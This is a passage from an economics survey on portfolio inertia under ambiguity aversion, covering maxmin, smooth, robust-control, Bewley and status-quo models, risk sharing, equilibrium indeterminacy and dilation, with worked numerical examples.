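Suppose that the chance of H is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, that utility is linear, and that φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more ambiguity aversion. She takes no position only at a price of 2.1. At a price of 2, each unit has an expected gain of −0.2 if the chance of H is 0.4 and 0.4 if it is 0.7, and her best position is about 1.16/a units. She buys about 0.12 units if a is 10 and about 0.001 units if a is 1,000. Her position approaches zero as a rises but remains positive for every finite a.

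The smooth model can therefore come as close as one likes to maxmin without producing an interval. Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* partly because it can represent investors who range from nearly ambiguity-neutral to nearly maxmin, and because its smoothness makes it easier to calibrate. In practice, a very ambiguity-averse smooth investor would be hard to tell from a maxmin one, since a small fee or a minimum order size would prevent her tiny trades.

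Lars Hansen, Thomas Sargent and their colleagues took another approach, which they based on the engineering theory of robust control. The investor has one reference distribution P but worries that it is wrong. Under *multiplier preferences*, she values a position by

min { E_Q[u] + θ × R(Q‖P) : all Q },

where R is relative entropy, a measure of how far Q departs from P, and Q may not give a positive chance to an event that P rules out. The number θ measures her confidence in P. As θ grows, the penalty makes departures from P count for less, and she behaves more like an expected utility investor.

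The formula contains a minimum, as maxmin does, but the penalty removes the kink. For a small position, the harm from using the wrong distribution is proportional to the position times the error, while the penalty grows with the square of the error. The worst-case error therefore shrinks as the position shrinks, and the loss from ambiguity is second-order in the size of the position.

Suppose the reference chance of H is 0.55, utility is linear and the price is 2. The investor buys about 0.1 × θ units. At that position, the distribution that minimises the formula gives H a chance of exactly 0.5, which makes the price fair. At any smaller position, the minimising distribution still favours buying more.

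Pathak's *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice* (2002) applies the same model to an investor who trades a stock continuously. Her demand is proportional to the stock's premium over the safe rate, so she holds none only if the premium is zero. In a variant by Pascal Maenhout, θ changes with the investor's own prospects, and ambiguity acts exactly like additional risk aversion, shrinking her position but never reducing it to zero. Pathak objects that this change cuts the model's link to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

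Hansen and Sargent's group also defined *constraint preferences*, in which the investor caps relative entropy and considers the worst distribution within the cap. This is maxmin with a particular set of priors, so the kink returns. In the example, a cap of about 0.02 allows chances of H from roughly 0.45 to 0.65, which gives an interval from 1.9 to 2.3.

Pathak describes the relation between the two models as weak. For any solution to the constraint problem, some θ makes the multiplier problem have the same solution, but no θ makes the two investors rank all options alike. The difference matters for portfolio inertia. If a constraint on relative entropy applies at every instant with ceiling τ, Pathak finds that a buyer acts as if the stock's premium were lower by

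s × √(2τ),

where s is the standard deviation of its return. With s at 20% and τ at 0.02, that is 4 percentage points. A short seller fears an equal error in the other direction, so at any premium between −4% and 4% the investor holds none of the stock.

### Incomplete preferences and status quo bias

Truman Bewley kept the set of priors in a 1986 theory but gave up the assumption that an investor can compare every two options. Under *Bewley preferences*, she prefers f to g only if

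E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

If some of her priors favour f and others favour g, she cannot rank the two acts. Because this leaves many choices undetermined, Bewley also assumed *inertia*, meaning that she keeps her current position unless she prefers an alternative.

Starting from certain wealth, a Bewley investor trades the asset that pays 1 or 3 only if she expects a profit under every prior. She therefore has the same no-trade interval as the maxmin investor, but for different reasons. At a price of 2.1, a maxmin investor with linear utility strictly prefers to stay out. A Bewley investor expects a profit from buying if the chance of H is 0.7 and a loss if it is 0.4, so she cannot rank buying against staying out. Without the assumption of inertia, nothing in her preferences would stop her from buying at 2.1. The assumption also makes her existing holdings matter in a way they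 do not under maxmin.

Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, starts with a person who favours whatever option she already has and derives the set of priors from that bias, rather than deriving the bias from the priors. She has one preference ranking for each possible status quo and another for when there is none. Under the main axiom, if she finds option g at least as good as another option f, either when f is the status quo or when there is none, she must strictly prefer g to f when g is the status quo.

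Together with more standard axioms, this implies that she leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under every prior in some set and better under at least one. Ortoleva thus derives the behaviour that Bewley assumed. He also specifies how she chooses between two options that both beat the status quo, which Bewley's theory leaves open. In one version of his model she uses expected utility with a single prior from inside the set, and in another she uses maxmin with a smaller set of priors.

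The first version can produce an interval for someone who would otherwise be neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. Suppose her single prior gives H a probability of 0.55, and her larger set of priors gives it probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7. She would value the asset at 2.1 if she had no status quo, but if her status quo is to hold cash, she has the maxmin interval from 1.8 to 2.4.

Her status quo can affect her choice even when she abandons it. If a bond costs 2 and pays 2.1 for certain, she prefers it to cash, so she will not stay in cash. But if the risky asset also costs 2, she chooses the bond, although both have an expected payoff of 2.1 under her single prior. She buys the risky asset only if it costs less than 1.8, which implies an expected return of more than 16%, against 5% on the bond. Ortoleva observes that an economist who ignored the status quo would mistake this for strong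 risk aversion.

### What Ellsberg's choices imply

All these results depend on a formula for the investor's preferences. Mukerji and Tallon wanted to connect Ellsberg's choices directly to portfolio inertia. They considered an investor who makes the usual Ellsberg choices at any stakes. She sees no ambiguity in the urn with known contents and is at least weakly risk averse about bets on it.

A ticket that pays $1 if red is drawn from the unknown urn trades at 50 cents. If she buys it, she gains 50 cents on red and loses 50 cents on black, and selling it short reverses these outcomes. In both cases, she strictly prefers the same bet on the known urn. But bets on the known urn have an average gain of zero, so a risk-averse person likes them no better than not betting. She must therefore strictly prefer holding no position to either buying or selling short at 50 cents. Mukerji and Tallon concluded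 from the continuity of her preferences that she also strictly prefers no position across a range of prices around 50 cents.

The last step has a gap, which Mukerji and Tallon later acknowledged in a paper with two other economists. *Comment on Ellsberg's two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity* (Higashi, Mukerji and colleagues, 2008) shows that the range of prices may shrink to nothing as the stakes fall. The counterexample is a smooth ambiguity investor who satisfies all the assumptions. She thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is equally likely to be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and her φ(x) is −e^(−x). She needs a bonus of about 4 cents to accept a bet that wins or loses $1 on that urn, but only about 0.04 cents for a bet of 10 cents. She would therefore buy some small fraction of the ticket at any price below 50 cents.

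To repair the result, Higashi and colleagues add an axiom called *Persistence*. It requires that, for some bet and some bonus, she prefers the known urn without the bonus to the unknown urn with it, however far both options shrink in the same proportion. They also assume that she never dislikes higher payoffs, and that if she accepts a bet, she accepts small enough fractions of it. The interval then exists, although 50 cents may not be its midpoint.

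An experiment can distinguish maxmin from the smooth model by shrinking the stakes and checking whether the investor still prefers the known urn. Suppose a maxmin investor puts the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6, and a $1 bet on the unknown urn comes with a 1-cent bonus. Her worst expected result is a loss of 19 cents, so she prefers the known urn. If the bet and the bonus are both cut to a tenth, the loss is 1.9 cents and she still prefers it. The smooth investor in the counterexample also prefers the known urn at the original stakes, because she needs a bonus of 4 cents to choose the unknown one. At a tenth of the stakes, the bonus of 0.1 cents is more than she needs, so she switches to the unknown urn.

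Higashi and colleagues call their counterexample a knife-edge case because it requires the investor's average chance of red to be exactly 1/2. If the average were even slightly higher, she would prefer the unknown urn for a small enough bet on red, and would no longer make Ellsberg's choices at every level of stakes. But 1/2 is the natural average when she has no reason to favour either colour, and the paper describes that symmetry as plausible, so the exception covers the case that matters most for Ellsberg's experiment.

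Mukerji and Tallon's other two results do not rely on the faulty step, and they provide a test for ambiguity that works even if the investor has first-order risk aversion. The test compares two assets with the same pair of payoffs. One asset's payoff depends on a balanced spinner with sectors of known size, and the other's depends on a real event, such as an election. If the investor's interval for the election asset extends beyond her interval for the spinner asset at both ends, she must regard some of the events as ambiguous.

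Suppose she has a rank-dependent attitude to risk, and her no-trade interval is 25 to 75 cents for a $1 ticket on half the spinner and 20 to 85 cents for a $1 ticket on the election. At 22 cents she buys the spinner ticket but not the election ticket. At 80 cents she sells the spinner ticket short but not the election ticket. She favours the spinner whether she is buying or selling, as Ellsberg's subjects favoured the known urn. A lower probability for the election result would lower both ends of her election interval, and a higher one would raise both, so no probability can account for the wider interval.

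The comparison involves bets at different prices, so Mukerji and Tallon need an additional axiom that adding the same fixed sum to two options must not reverse the investor's ranking of very small fractions of them. The experimenter may also need to try spinner sectors of several sizes to find one whose interval lies inside the election ticket's interval. If the investor has a single price for each spinner ticket, the test is simpler, because any interval for the election ticket is then a sign of ambiguity. The prize need not be money, and the experimenter does not need to know how much the investor values it.

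The test works in only one direction. A smooth ambiguity investor has no interval for either asset, so the absence of an interval does not show that an investor regards the election as unambiguous. Mukerji and Tallon also assume that the investor can rank every pair of options. Without that assumption, an experimenter who sees her refuse both trades cannot tell from the refusals alone whether she prefers to stay out, like a maxmin investor, or cannot compare the options, like a Bewley investor.

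## What changes when the investor or the market already carries the uncertainty?

A maxmin investor and a Bewley investor have the same no-trade interval if both start with cash, but they behave differently if they already own the asset. The value of a maxmin investor's position has its kink where her total wealth is the same in every state, so if she starts there, she doesn't trade across a range of prices. If she starts with an exposure, she trades to get rid of it, whereas a Bewley investor tends to keep whatever she has.

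### Selling what she already owns

In the earlier example, an asset pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H, and an investor puts the chance of L between 0.3 and 0.6. The asset's lower and upper expectations are 1.8 and 2.4, so at a price of 2.0 she would not trade if she had only cash. If she is risk neutral and already owns two units, she sells both. Each sale replaces a unit she values at 1.8 with 2.0 in cash, so she goes from a worst-case expected value of 3.6 to a certain 4. She does not sell a third unit because that would be a short sale, in which she would receive 2.0 and, in her worst case, owe 2.4 on average.

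She also sells both units at every price between 1.8 and 2.4, so her final holding is zero throughout that range. She is content to keep exactly two units only at 1.8, because below that price she wants more. In *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity*, Anthropelos and Schneider (2022) prove the corresponding result for risk-averse investors. An investor whose existing exposure consists of units of the asset itself leaves it unchanged at only one price, and she sells exactly what she owns throughout the original no-trade interval.

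Risk aversion did not change the ends of the interval for an investor with cash, but it does change the price at which an owner starts to sell. If the owner has logarithmic utility and 8 in cash besides her two units, she has 10 in L and 14 in H. She now starts to sell at about 1.65, sells three quarters of a unit at 1.7, and sells both units at prices from 1.8 to 2.4.

### Buying insurance

Now suppose that she cannot sell the asset but can buy a claim that pays 1 in L and nothing in H. The claim's expected payoff is the probability of L, so an investor without exposure buys it only at a price below 0.3. But she is risk-neutral and owns two units of the asset, which pay her 2 in L and 6 in H. Under her worst prior, the probability of L is therefore 0.6, so she values the claim at 0.6. With four claims, she receives 6 in both states, less what she paid. A fifth would leave her with less in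 H than in L, so she would value it at only 0.3. At any price between 0.3 and 0.6, she buys exactly four.

At a price of 0.5, buying four claims costs her 2 and leaves her with 4 for certain, the same as selling both units of the asset at 2.0. The two trades are equivalent because one unit of the asset plus two claims pays 3 in either state.

A risk-neutral owner who was sure that the probability of L was 0.45, the middle of the range, would pay at most 0.45 for a claim. Ambiguity raises that limit to 0.6 for the maxmin owner and lowers it to 0.3 for an investor with cash.

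A Bewley owner changes her position only if the new one is better under every prior. Selling a unit at 2.0 makes her better off if the probability of H is 0.4 but worse off if it is 0.7, so she keeps both units. She pays at most 0.3 for the claim, since she must expect a profit even at the lowest probability of L she considers possible. The table gives the thresholds for risk-neutral investors.

| Investor | Buys the asset below | Sells the asset above | Pays for the claim at most |
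|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, cash only | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Maxmin, owns two units | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Bewley, cash only | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Bewley, owns two units | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), the published version of his 1986 paper, Bewley remarks that people with Gilboa–Schmeidler preferences "would be very apt to buy insurance". He adds that such a person may behave much like an expected utility maximiser unless her utility is the same in every state. The owner above behaves this way until she has bought her fourth claim, because until then she acts as if the probability of L were 0.6.

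Bewley proposed a test based on this difference, using small insurance contracts against an event that would hurt some people and not others, such as the loss of a particular job. An experimenter would check whether the people it would hurt will pay as much for the insurance as the others demand to sell it. In the example, an unexposed seller of the claim asks for at least 0.6 under either theory. A maxmin owner will pay up to 0.6, so there is no gap, while a Bewley owner will pay only 0.3.

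Bewley cites experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that tend to confirm such a gap even when the insured event would hurt the buyer. This supports his theory, but he acknowledges that a gap could have other explanations, including private information. He also expects his own test to be hard to interpret.

### Exposure that the asset cannot remove

Many investors carry uncertainty that no position in the asset on offer would cancel, such as uncertainty about their future wages. Anthropelos and Schneider study an investor who has a reference distribution and considers every distribution within a certain distance of it. If the distance is not too large, her worst-case value for final wealth W is

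E₀[u(W)] − δ × S₀[u(W)],

where E₀ and S₀ are the mean and standard deviation under the reference distribution, and δ is larger the more distributions she considers. With cash only and a single asset X, she has a no-trade interval from E₀[X] − δ S₀[X] to E₀[X] + δ S₀[X]. For the asset that pays 1 or 3, a reference chance of 0.55 for H and a δ of about 0.3 give the familiar interval from 1.8 to 2.4.

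Suppose that this investor has linear utility and an uncertain income. Its standard deviation equals that of one unit of the asset, and the two are uncorrelated under the reference distribution. Standard deviations of uncorrelated payoffs do not simply add up, so buying n units raises the cost of ambiguity by only

0.3 × (√(1 + n²) − 1).

One unit adds 0.12 to the cost, compared with 0.3 for an investor with cash. A tenth of a unit adds 0.0015 instead of 0.03, and a hundredth adds 0.000015 instead of 0.003. The cost is now second-order in the size of the trade, so a small enough trade is worthwhile at any price except 2.1. At 2.0 she buys about 0.35 units.

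More generally, Anthropelos and Schneider find that the interval shrinks to a single price whenever the existing exposure is linearly independent of the asset's payoff, meaning that no position in the asset could make the investor's wealth certain. In the linear example, that price is 2.1 − 0.3ρ by their formula, where ρ is the correlation between her income and the asset. If her income consists of units of the asset, ρ is 1 and the price is 1.8, as it was for the owner of two units. If her income offsets the asset perfectly, the price is 2.4.

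When the exposure is small, the practical change is smaller than the formal result suggests. If her income varied only a hundredth as much, she would buy about 0.0035 units at a price of 2.0. A modest fee would deter a trade of that size, and she would look like an investor with an ordinary no-trade interval.

The result also depends on the set of priors. In Anthropelos and Schneider's set, only certain or impossible events have known probabilities, so any variation in wealth exposes the investor to ambiguity. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the chance of red is known. Suppose a risk-neutral investor will receive $10 if the ball is red. Her wealth is uncertain, but its expected value is the same under all her priors. She still refuses to trade the $1 ticket on black at any price in its old interval, from about 17 to 50 cents. The interval therefore disappears only if her existing wealth depends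 on probabilities that she does not know.

In *Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues consider an investor who knows the mean and standard deviation of every asset's return but not the correlations between returns. She values a portfolio by its expected return minus a penalty for variance, computed using the worst correlations she considers possible. A portfolio with a single risky asset has the same variance whatever the correlations are, so it carries risk but no ambiguity.

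With two assets, the outcome depends on their *Sharpe ratios*, which are their expected returns above the safe rate divided by their standard deviations. Suppose both assets have a standard deviation of 20%, and their expected returns above the safe rate are 8% and 4%. Their Sharpe ratios are then 0.4 and 0.2. The investor thinks the correlation between the assets could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

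If she holds the first asset and considers buying the second, she fears a correlation of 0.8, because the second would then add most to her risk. She buys it only if its Sharpe ratio is above 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If she considers selling it short, she fears a correlation of 0.2, because the short position would then offset little of her risk. She sells it short only if its Sharpe ratio is below 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. She therefore holds none of the second asset while its premium is between 1.6% and 6.4%, and her holding of the first does not change over that range. An investor who knew the correlation was 0.5 would hold none of the second asset only at a premium of exactly 4%.

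Jiang and colleagues find that this pattern extends to any number of assets. The investor's portfolio either contains only some of the assets or does not depend on which correlations in her set are correct. If she knows almost nothing about the correlations, she holds only the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio. The pattern disappears under the smooth ambiguity model, in which she adjusts her portfolio after any small change in a Sharpe ratio.

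Ambiguity about average returns could keep an investor out of every risky asset, but under ambiguity about correlations she still holds at least one, because each asset is attractive by itself and only the benefit of combining them is in doubt.

### Markets in which everyone can be insured

A single investor can get rid of her exposure if someone will take it at an acceptable price. Whether everyone in a market can do so at once depends on whether their exposures cancel. There is *aggregate uncertainty* if the economy's total wealth varies from state to state.

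Suppose the oil price is high in state H and low in state L. The owner of a well has 8 in cash and one unit of the asset that pays 1 in L and 3 in H, so her wealth is 9 in L and 11 in H. The owner of an airline has 12 in cash but owes one unit of the same asset, so his wealth is 11 in L and 9 in H. Their total wealth is 20 in either state. Both have logarithmic utility and put the chance of H between 0.4 and 0.7. At any price from 1.8 to 2.4, she wants to sell her unit and he wants to buy one to cancel what he owes. After the trade, neither is exposed to the oil price.

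Such an outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other division of the total would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Under expected utility, full insurance is Pareto optimal only if everyone has the same prior. People with even slightly different probabilities should therefore bet with one another, but actual betting is fairly rare. In *Sharing beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2000) found a much weaker condition for maxmin investors. Without aggregate uncertainty, the Pareto optimal allocations provide full insurance if and only if at least one prior belongs to every investor's set.

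One direction of the proof resembles the fair-gamble argument for a single investor. Suppose everyone is fully insured and shares the prior P. A bet only moves wealth between them, so their expected gains under P add up to zero. If one person gains on average under P, another loses, and with concave utility the loser's worst-case expected utility falls. For the other direction, suppose two investors share no prior. A line can then separate their sets of priors, so some bet has a positive expected gain for one investor under all her priors, and the reverse bet has a positive expected gain for the other under all of his.

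For instance, if the airline owner puts the chance of H between 0.6 and 0.9, he and the well owner share the priors from 0.6 to 0.7 and do not bet once they are insured. If he puts it between 0.8 and 0.9, he will buy the asset below 2.6 and she will sell it short above 2.4, so they bet at a price of 2.5.

Three or more people can all gain from a bet even when every pair of them shares a prior. Suppose there are three states and three people, each of whom is sure that a different state has a chance of at most 0.3. Any two of them share the prior that gives their own two states 0.3 each and the remaining state 0.4, so no two would bet with each other. But all three share no prior, because three chances of at most 0.3 cannot add up to 1. Suppose each person pays 2 if his own unlikely state occurs and receives 1 otherwise. The payments balance in every state, and each person expects to gain at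 least 0.1.

For Choquet investors, the shared-prior condition is that the cores of their capacities have an element in common. *Optimal risk-sharing rules and equilibria with Choquet-expected-utility* (Chateauneuf, Dana and Tallon, 2000) shows that, without aggregate risk, this condition is sufficient for full insurance even if preferences are not convex. The condition is not always necessary in a small economy with non-convex capacities, but *Sharing beliefs and the absence of betting in the Choquet expected utility model* (Billot and others, 2002) shows that it is both necessary and sufficient in a large economy.

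Derivatives markets have no aggregate exposure, since every long position has a matching short one. Anthropelos and Schneider find that if traders in such a market have the same or similar beliefs, the best outcome is for nobody to trade. According to them, trade may require people who like ambiguity. The investor with α = 0.4 in an earlier example would take either side of the trade at 2.1, so two such investors can trade with each other at that price even though their beliefs are identical.

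### Prices that supply and demand do not settle

If the well owner and the airline owner were expected utility investors who gave H a chance of 0.55, they would also trade to full insurance, but only at a price of 2.1. With maxmin preferences, every price from 1.8 to 2.4 makes supply equal demand. The price determines how they divide the total. The well owner ends up with 9.8 for certain if the price is 1.8 and 10.4 if it is 2.4. In 2004 Rose-Anne Dana showed more generally that equilibrium in a Choquet economy is indeterminate when several priors in the core give the same lowest expectation of total wealth and the expected values of people's own endowments differ among those priors.

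Larry Epstein and Tan Wang first found this indeterminacy in a 1994 model of asset prices over time. According to a survey by Billot and colleagues, the model has a single representative investor who owns the economy's productive assets. At a kink, she is willing to keep what she has at many different prices, so prices can differ between two states with the same endowment or fluctuate with events that don't affect output. The model has no trade because it has only one investor.

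The indeterminacy arises only when total wealth is exactly equal across some states. If total wealth in the oil example were 20.01 in H and 20 in L, both owners would be slightly poorer in L, so both would use the prior that gives H a chance of 0.4. The price would then be close to 1.8. If the extra 0.01 came in L instead, the price would be close to 2.4. Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon proved in 2012 that equilibrium is determinate for almost all endowments.

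Michael Mandler replied in 2013 that investment can bring about the exceptional cases. Ambiguity-averse people value production that makes up for shortfalls in bad states, so they invest until total wealth is equal across states, which is where prices become indeterminate. Near that point, small changes in supply cause large changes in price. His argument makes the indeterminacy harder to dismiss as a coincidence, but it applies only if technology can equalize wealth across states.

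### When someone must bear the uncertainty

If total wealth varies, the investors cannot all be fully insured, and the kink at certainty no longer has much effect. Suppose the well owner receives 1 in L and 6 in H, and the airline owner receives 3 in L and 2 in H, so their total is 4 in L and 8 in H. They again have logarithmic utility and put the chance of H between 0.4 and 0.7. In equilibrium, the well owner gives up 2.4 in H in exchange for 0.8 in L. She ends up with 1.8 in L and 3.6 in H, and the airline owner ends up with 2.2 in L and 4.4 in H.

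Both owners are now poorer in L, so both use the prior that gives H a probability of 0.4. Expected utility investors who were certain of that probability would make the same trade at the same price. Nothing would change if both owners raised the upper end of their range from 0.7 to 0.9, whereas a maxmin investor with cash who did the same would have a wider no-trade interval.

*Optimal risk-sharing rules and equilibria with Choquet-expected-utility* gives the general result that investors who share a convex capacity have the same Pareto optimal allocations as expected utility investors who share a probability. These allocations do not depend on the capacity. They are comonotone, meaning that everyone's wealth rises and falls with the total, so all the investors weight the states in the same way. Ambiguity aversion on its own therefore does little to explain why markets freeze when uncertainty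 rises. The result relies on a common capacity, and the optimal allocations are much more complicated to characterise when capacities differ.

Chateauneuf and Luciano de Castro showed in 2011 that if people's endowments are unambiguous, greater ambiguity aversion leaves fewer trades that would benefit everyone involved, and may leave none. As with a single investor, this result requires a starting position free of ambiguity.

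### When the hedge is itself ambiguous

Mukerji and Tallon (2001) built an equilibrium model in which people can share their income risks only by trading ambiguous assets. Each asset's payoff depends partly on the states that affect people's incomes and partly on something specific to that asset, such as the performance of the company that issued it. If investors are sufficiently averse to the ambiguity about the second part, they don't trade the assets and keep their risky incomes.

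Suppose both owners have logarithmic utility and know that L and H are equally likely. The well owner receives 4 in L and 6 in H, and the airline owner receives 6 in L and 4 in H. The well owner would pay up to 0.6 per unit for a small amount of a claim that pays 1 in L, and the airline owner would sell it for anything above 0.4, so they would trade.

But the only asset available is a share that pays 1 in L and nothing in H, plus 1 if the company's own project succeeds. Both owners put the chance of success between 0.35 and 0.65, whatever the oil price. The buyer's worst case is a 0.35 chance, so she pays at most 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95. The seller's worst case is a 0.65 chance, so he asks for at least 0.4 + 0.65 = 1.05, and they do not trade. If both knew that the chance was 0.5, she would pay up to 1.1, he would accept 0.9, and they would trade.

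The earlier hedgers traded because the asset reduced an exposure they already had. Here the share reduces exposure to oil risk but adds exposure to the company's project. Neither owner's income depends on that project before the trade, so taking on its ambiguity causes a first-order loss in utility. They won't trade if this loss exceeds the gain from sharing the oil risk.

Spreading the purchase over many companies would not make the trade worthwhile, because it would remove the variance but not the ambiguity, as with the uncorrelated stocks earlier. Billot and colleagues report that diversification also fails in Mukerji and Tallon's model when investors are sufficiently ambiguity averse. Mukerji and Tallon later used a similar argument to explain why people may avoid contracts indexed to prices, including wage contracts. If relative prices are ambiguous, indexation can add uncertainty to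 a contract meant to reduce it.

### Staying out of a market and not trading

David Easley and Maureen O'Hara proposed a model in 2009 in which ambiguity-averse investors, whom they call naive, hold no risky assets, while sophisticated investors hold them all. As Billot and colleagues point out, this nonparticipation is different from a market freeze. Naive investors who start with risky assets must sell them to reach a holding of zero.

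In a simple example, every investor starts with one unit of the asset that pays 1 or 3. Half of the investors are sophisticated, expect a payoff of 2.1, and treat the risk of holding n units as a cost of 0.05 × n². The other half have the same attitude to risk but are maxmin investors with a no-trade interval from 1.8 to 2.4. If everyone were sophisticated, each would keep one unit at a price of 2.0. With the maxmin investors, the price is 1.9. Because of ambiguity aversion, they sell all their units, half of the total, to the sophisticated investors, who then hold two units each.

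The maxmin investors stay out of the market only if sophisticated investors make up at least a third of it. If there were fewer, each sophisticated investor would have to hold more than three units, and would do so only at a price below 1.8. At such a price, the maxmin investors would want to hold some of the asset too.

A rise in ambiguity can thus increase trade among people who already hold risky assets. Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Trading ambiguity* with smooth ambiguity preferences, which have no kink. In their model, investors differ in ambiguity aversion and assets differ in ambiguity. The model accounts for the observation that when uncertainty increases, trading tends to rise and individual investors tend to move into safer assets.

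### Markets of Bewley investors

Exposure does not have the same effect in a market of Bewley investors. In the earlier example, one owner receives 9 and 11 and the other 11 and 9, with logarithmic utility and chances of H from 0.4 to 0.7. If they were Bewley investors, the well owner would sell her unit only above about 2.31, because only then would she expect to benefit under every prior. The airline owner would buy one only below about 1.90. They would not trade, although their exposures would cancel exactly. Bewley noted that this outcome is still Pareto optimal, because neither person definitely prefers any available trade. If the incomes were much more unequal, the owners would trade, because sharing risk would then benefit both of them under every prior.

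Rigotti and Shannon generalised Bewley's argument in 2005. They showed that if people's beliefs overlap sufficiently, there is a continuum of equilibrium prices and allocations for every initial endowment. Under maxmin, this indeterminacy requires total wealth to be equal across some states. They also showed that Bewley investors may trade assets that depend on events with known probabilities but not assets that depend on ambiguous events. As the ambiguity shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach those of an economy with only risk.

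## What happens to the interval over time and with new information?

So far, each investor has traded once, with the information she had at the start. If she can revise her position at every moment, she still stays out of an asset over a range of expected returns. News can narrow that range or widen it, and sometimes every possible piece of news would widen it.

### Continuous trading

In 1969 Robert Merton worked out how much an investor should hold of a stock that she can trade continuously. If she knows the stock's average return and volatility, and her relative risk aversion is constant at R, she keeps a fixed share of her wealth in it:

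e / (R × s²),

where e is the expected return above the safe interest rate and s is the standard deviation of the return. If she knows e only to within κ either way, the maxmin investor adjusts it as she did in the one-period case. She uses e − κ when she buys and e + κ when she sells short, and she holds nothing if e is between −κ and κ.

If a stock has an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 20%, an investor with risk aversion of 3 who follows Merton's rule puts 41.7% of her wealth in it. That share falls to 25% if κ is 2%, and to zero if κ is 5% or more.

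Lin and Riedel (2014), in *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, prove a general version of this rule. Their investor knows only upper and lower bounds for the stock's average return and for its volatility, and both may change from moment to moment within those bounds. She acts like an expected utility investor with a single worst-case prior. If the safe rate lies within the bounds for the average return, the stock's average return under that prior equals the safe rate, so she holds none of it. The worst case for volatility is the upper bound, whether she buys or sells short. Ambiguity about volatility therefore shrinks her position but does not create a no-trade interval. If volatility in the example might be as high as 25%, she would reduce her holding from 41.7% to 26.7% even with κ at zero.

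Uncertainty about the interest rate can have the opposite effect. Lin and Riedel find that if it is large enough, the investor may put all her wealth into the stock. She then neither saves nor borrows, so the interest rate does not affect her. Suppose the stock's average return is 14%, with volatility and risk aversion as before, and the interest rate can be anywhere from 1% to 3%. If she saves, her worst case is a rate of 1%, at which Merton's rule puts 108% of her wealth in the stock, so she stops saving. If she borrows, her worst case is 3%, at which the rule gives 92%, so she stops borrowing. The kink is now at a holding of 100% instead of zero.

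With several stocks, the shape of the set of priors matters. Biagini and Pınar (2015), in *The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor*, assume that errors in the estimated returns share a single limit, so that not every stock can have its worst return at once. The investor then scales down all her holdings by the same factor,

(H − ε) / H,

where H is the Sharpe ratio of the best available portfolio and ε measures how far the true returns may be from her estimates. She holds no stocks once ε reaches H. For one stock this is the κ rule with κ = ε × s.

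The investor can also buy a second, uncorrelated stock with an expected excess return of 2% and the same 20% volatility. If each stock has its own κ of 2%, she holds 25% of her wealth in the first and none in the second. Under Biagini and Pınar's limit with ε at 0.1, she holds about 26% in the first and 10% in the second.

Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, find that ambiguity can raise an investor's total holding of risky assets above Merton's level, because she may shift from the more ambiguous asset to the less ambiguous one. They suggest that this could help explain why investors favour shares from their own country.

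The κ rule can produce the same result. Suppose that a domestic stock has an expected excess return of 3% and volatility of 10%, a foreign stock has 10% and 40%, and their correlation is 0.5. Only the foreign stock's average return is ambiguous. With risk aversion of 3, the investor's holdings are:

| κ for the foreign stock | Domestic | Foreign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
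| 2% | 88.9% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Since the two stocks tend to move together, owning less of the foreign one makes the domestic one less risky to add. The domestic stock is also much less volatile, so she buys more of it than she gives up of the foreign one.

### News that widens the interval

An investor with a single prior updates it by Bayes' rule when she learns something, but an investor with a set of priors can update in more than one way. Under *prior-by-prior updating*, she applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. Under the *Dempster–Shafer rule*, she keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those.

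Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If an investor puts the chance of black between 1/6 and 1/2 and then learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, prior-by-prior updating gives red a chance between 0.4 and 0.67. The Dempster–Shafer rule keeps only the prior with the most black balls, so it gives red a chance of exactly 0.4.

Prior-by-prior updating can widen an interval even when the news has no bearing on what she is unsure about. Suppose that she puts the probability of an event H between 0.1 and 0.9, and that someone is about to toss a fair coin that is independent of H. A ticket pays $1 if "heads" and H are both true or both false. If H has probability q, the ticket pays with probability

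½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

This holds for every q, so before the toss there is only one price, 50 cents, at which she holds no ticket. If the coin lands heads, the ticket pays only if H is true, and if it lands tails, only if H is false. Either way, the chance that it pays now lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and her no-trade interval runs from 10 to 90 cents.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. Before the toss, the ticket was equally likely to be a bet on H or against it, so her uncertainty about H cancelled out. The toss removes this hedge without giving her any information about H. The Dempster–Shafer rule does not prevent the widening here, because every prior gave heads the same probability, so she discards none of them.

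Asano (2004), in *Portfolio Inertia and ε-Contaminations*, gives conditions under which news widens the interval for an investor whose doubts take a particular form. She has a reference distribution but suspects that it may be wrong, so her set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the reference distribution and weight ε to any distribution at all. Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki had shown that both updating rules lead to the same result for such a set. After news E with reference probability P(E), she has a set of the same form around the updated reference distribution, but ε rises to

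ε / ((1 − ε) × P(E) + ε).

If ε is 0.1 and P(E) is 0.5, the new value is about 0.18. Her doubt grows because her set includes distributions under which E was certain to happen, and those gain weight when E occurs.

News also shifts the reference distribution, which might move the whole interval up or down. Asano proves that the new interval extends beyond the old one at both ends if

ε > δ × P(E) / ((1 − P(E)) × m),

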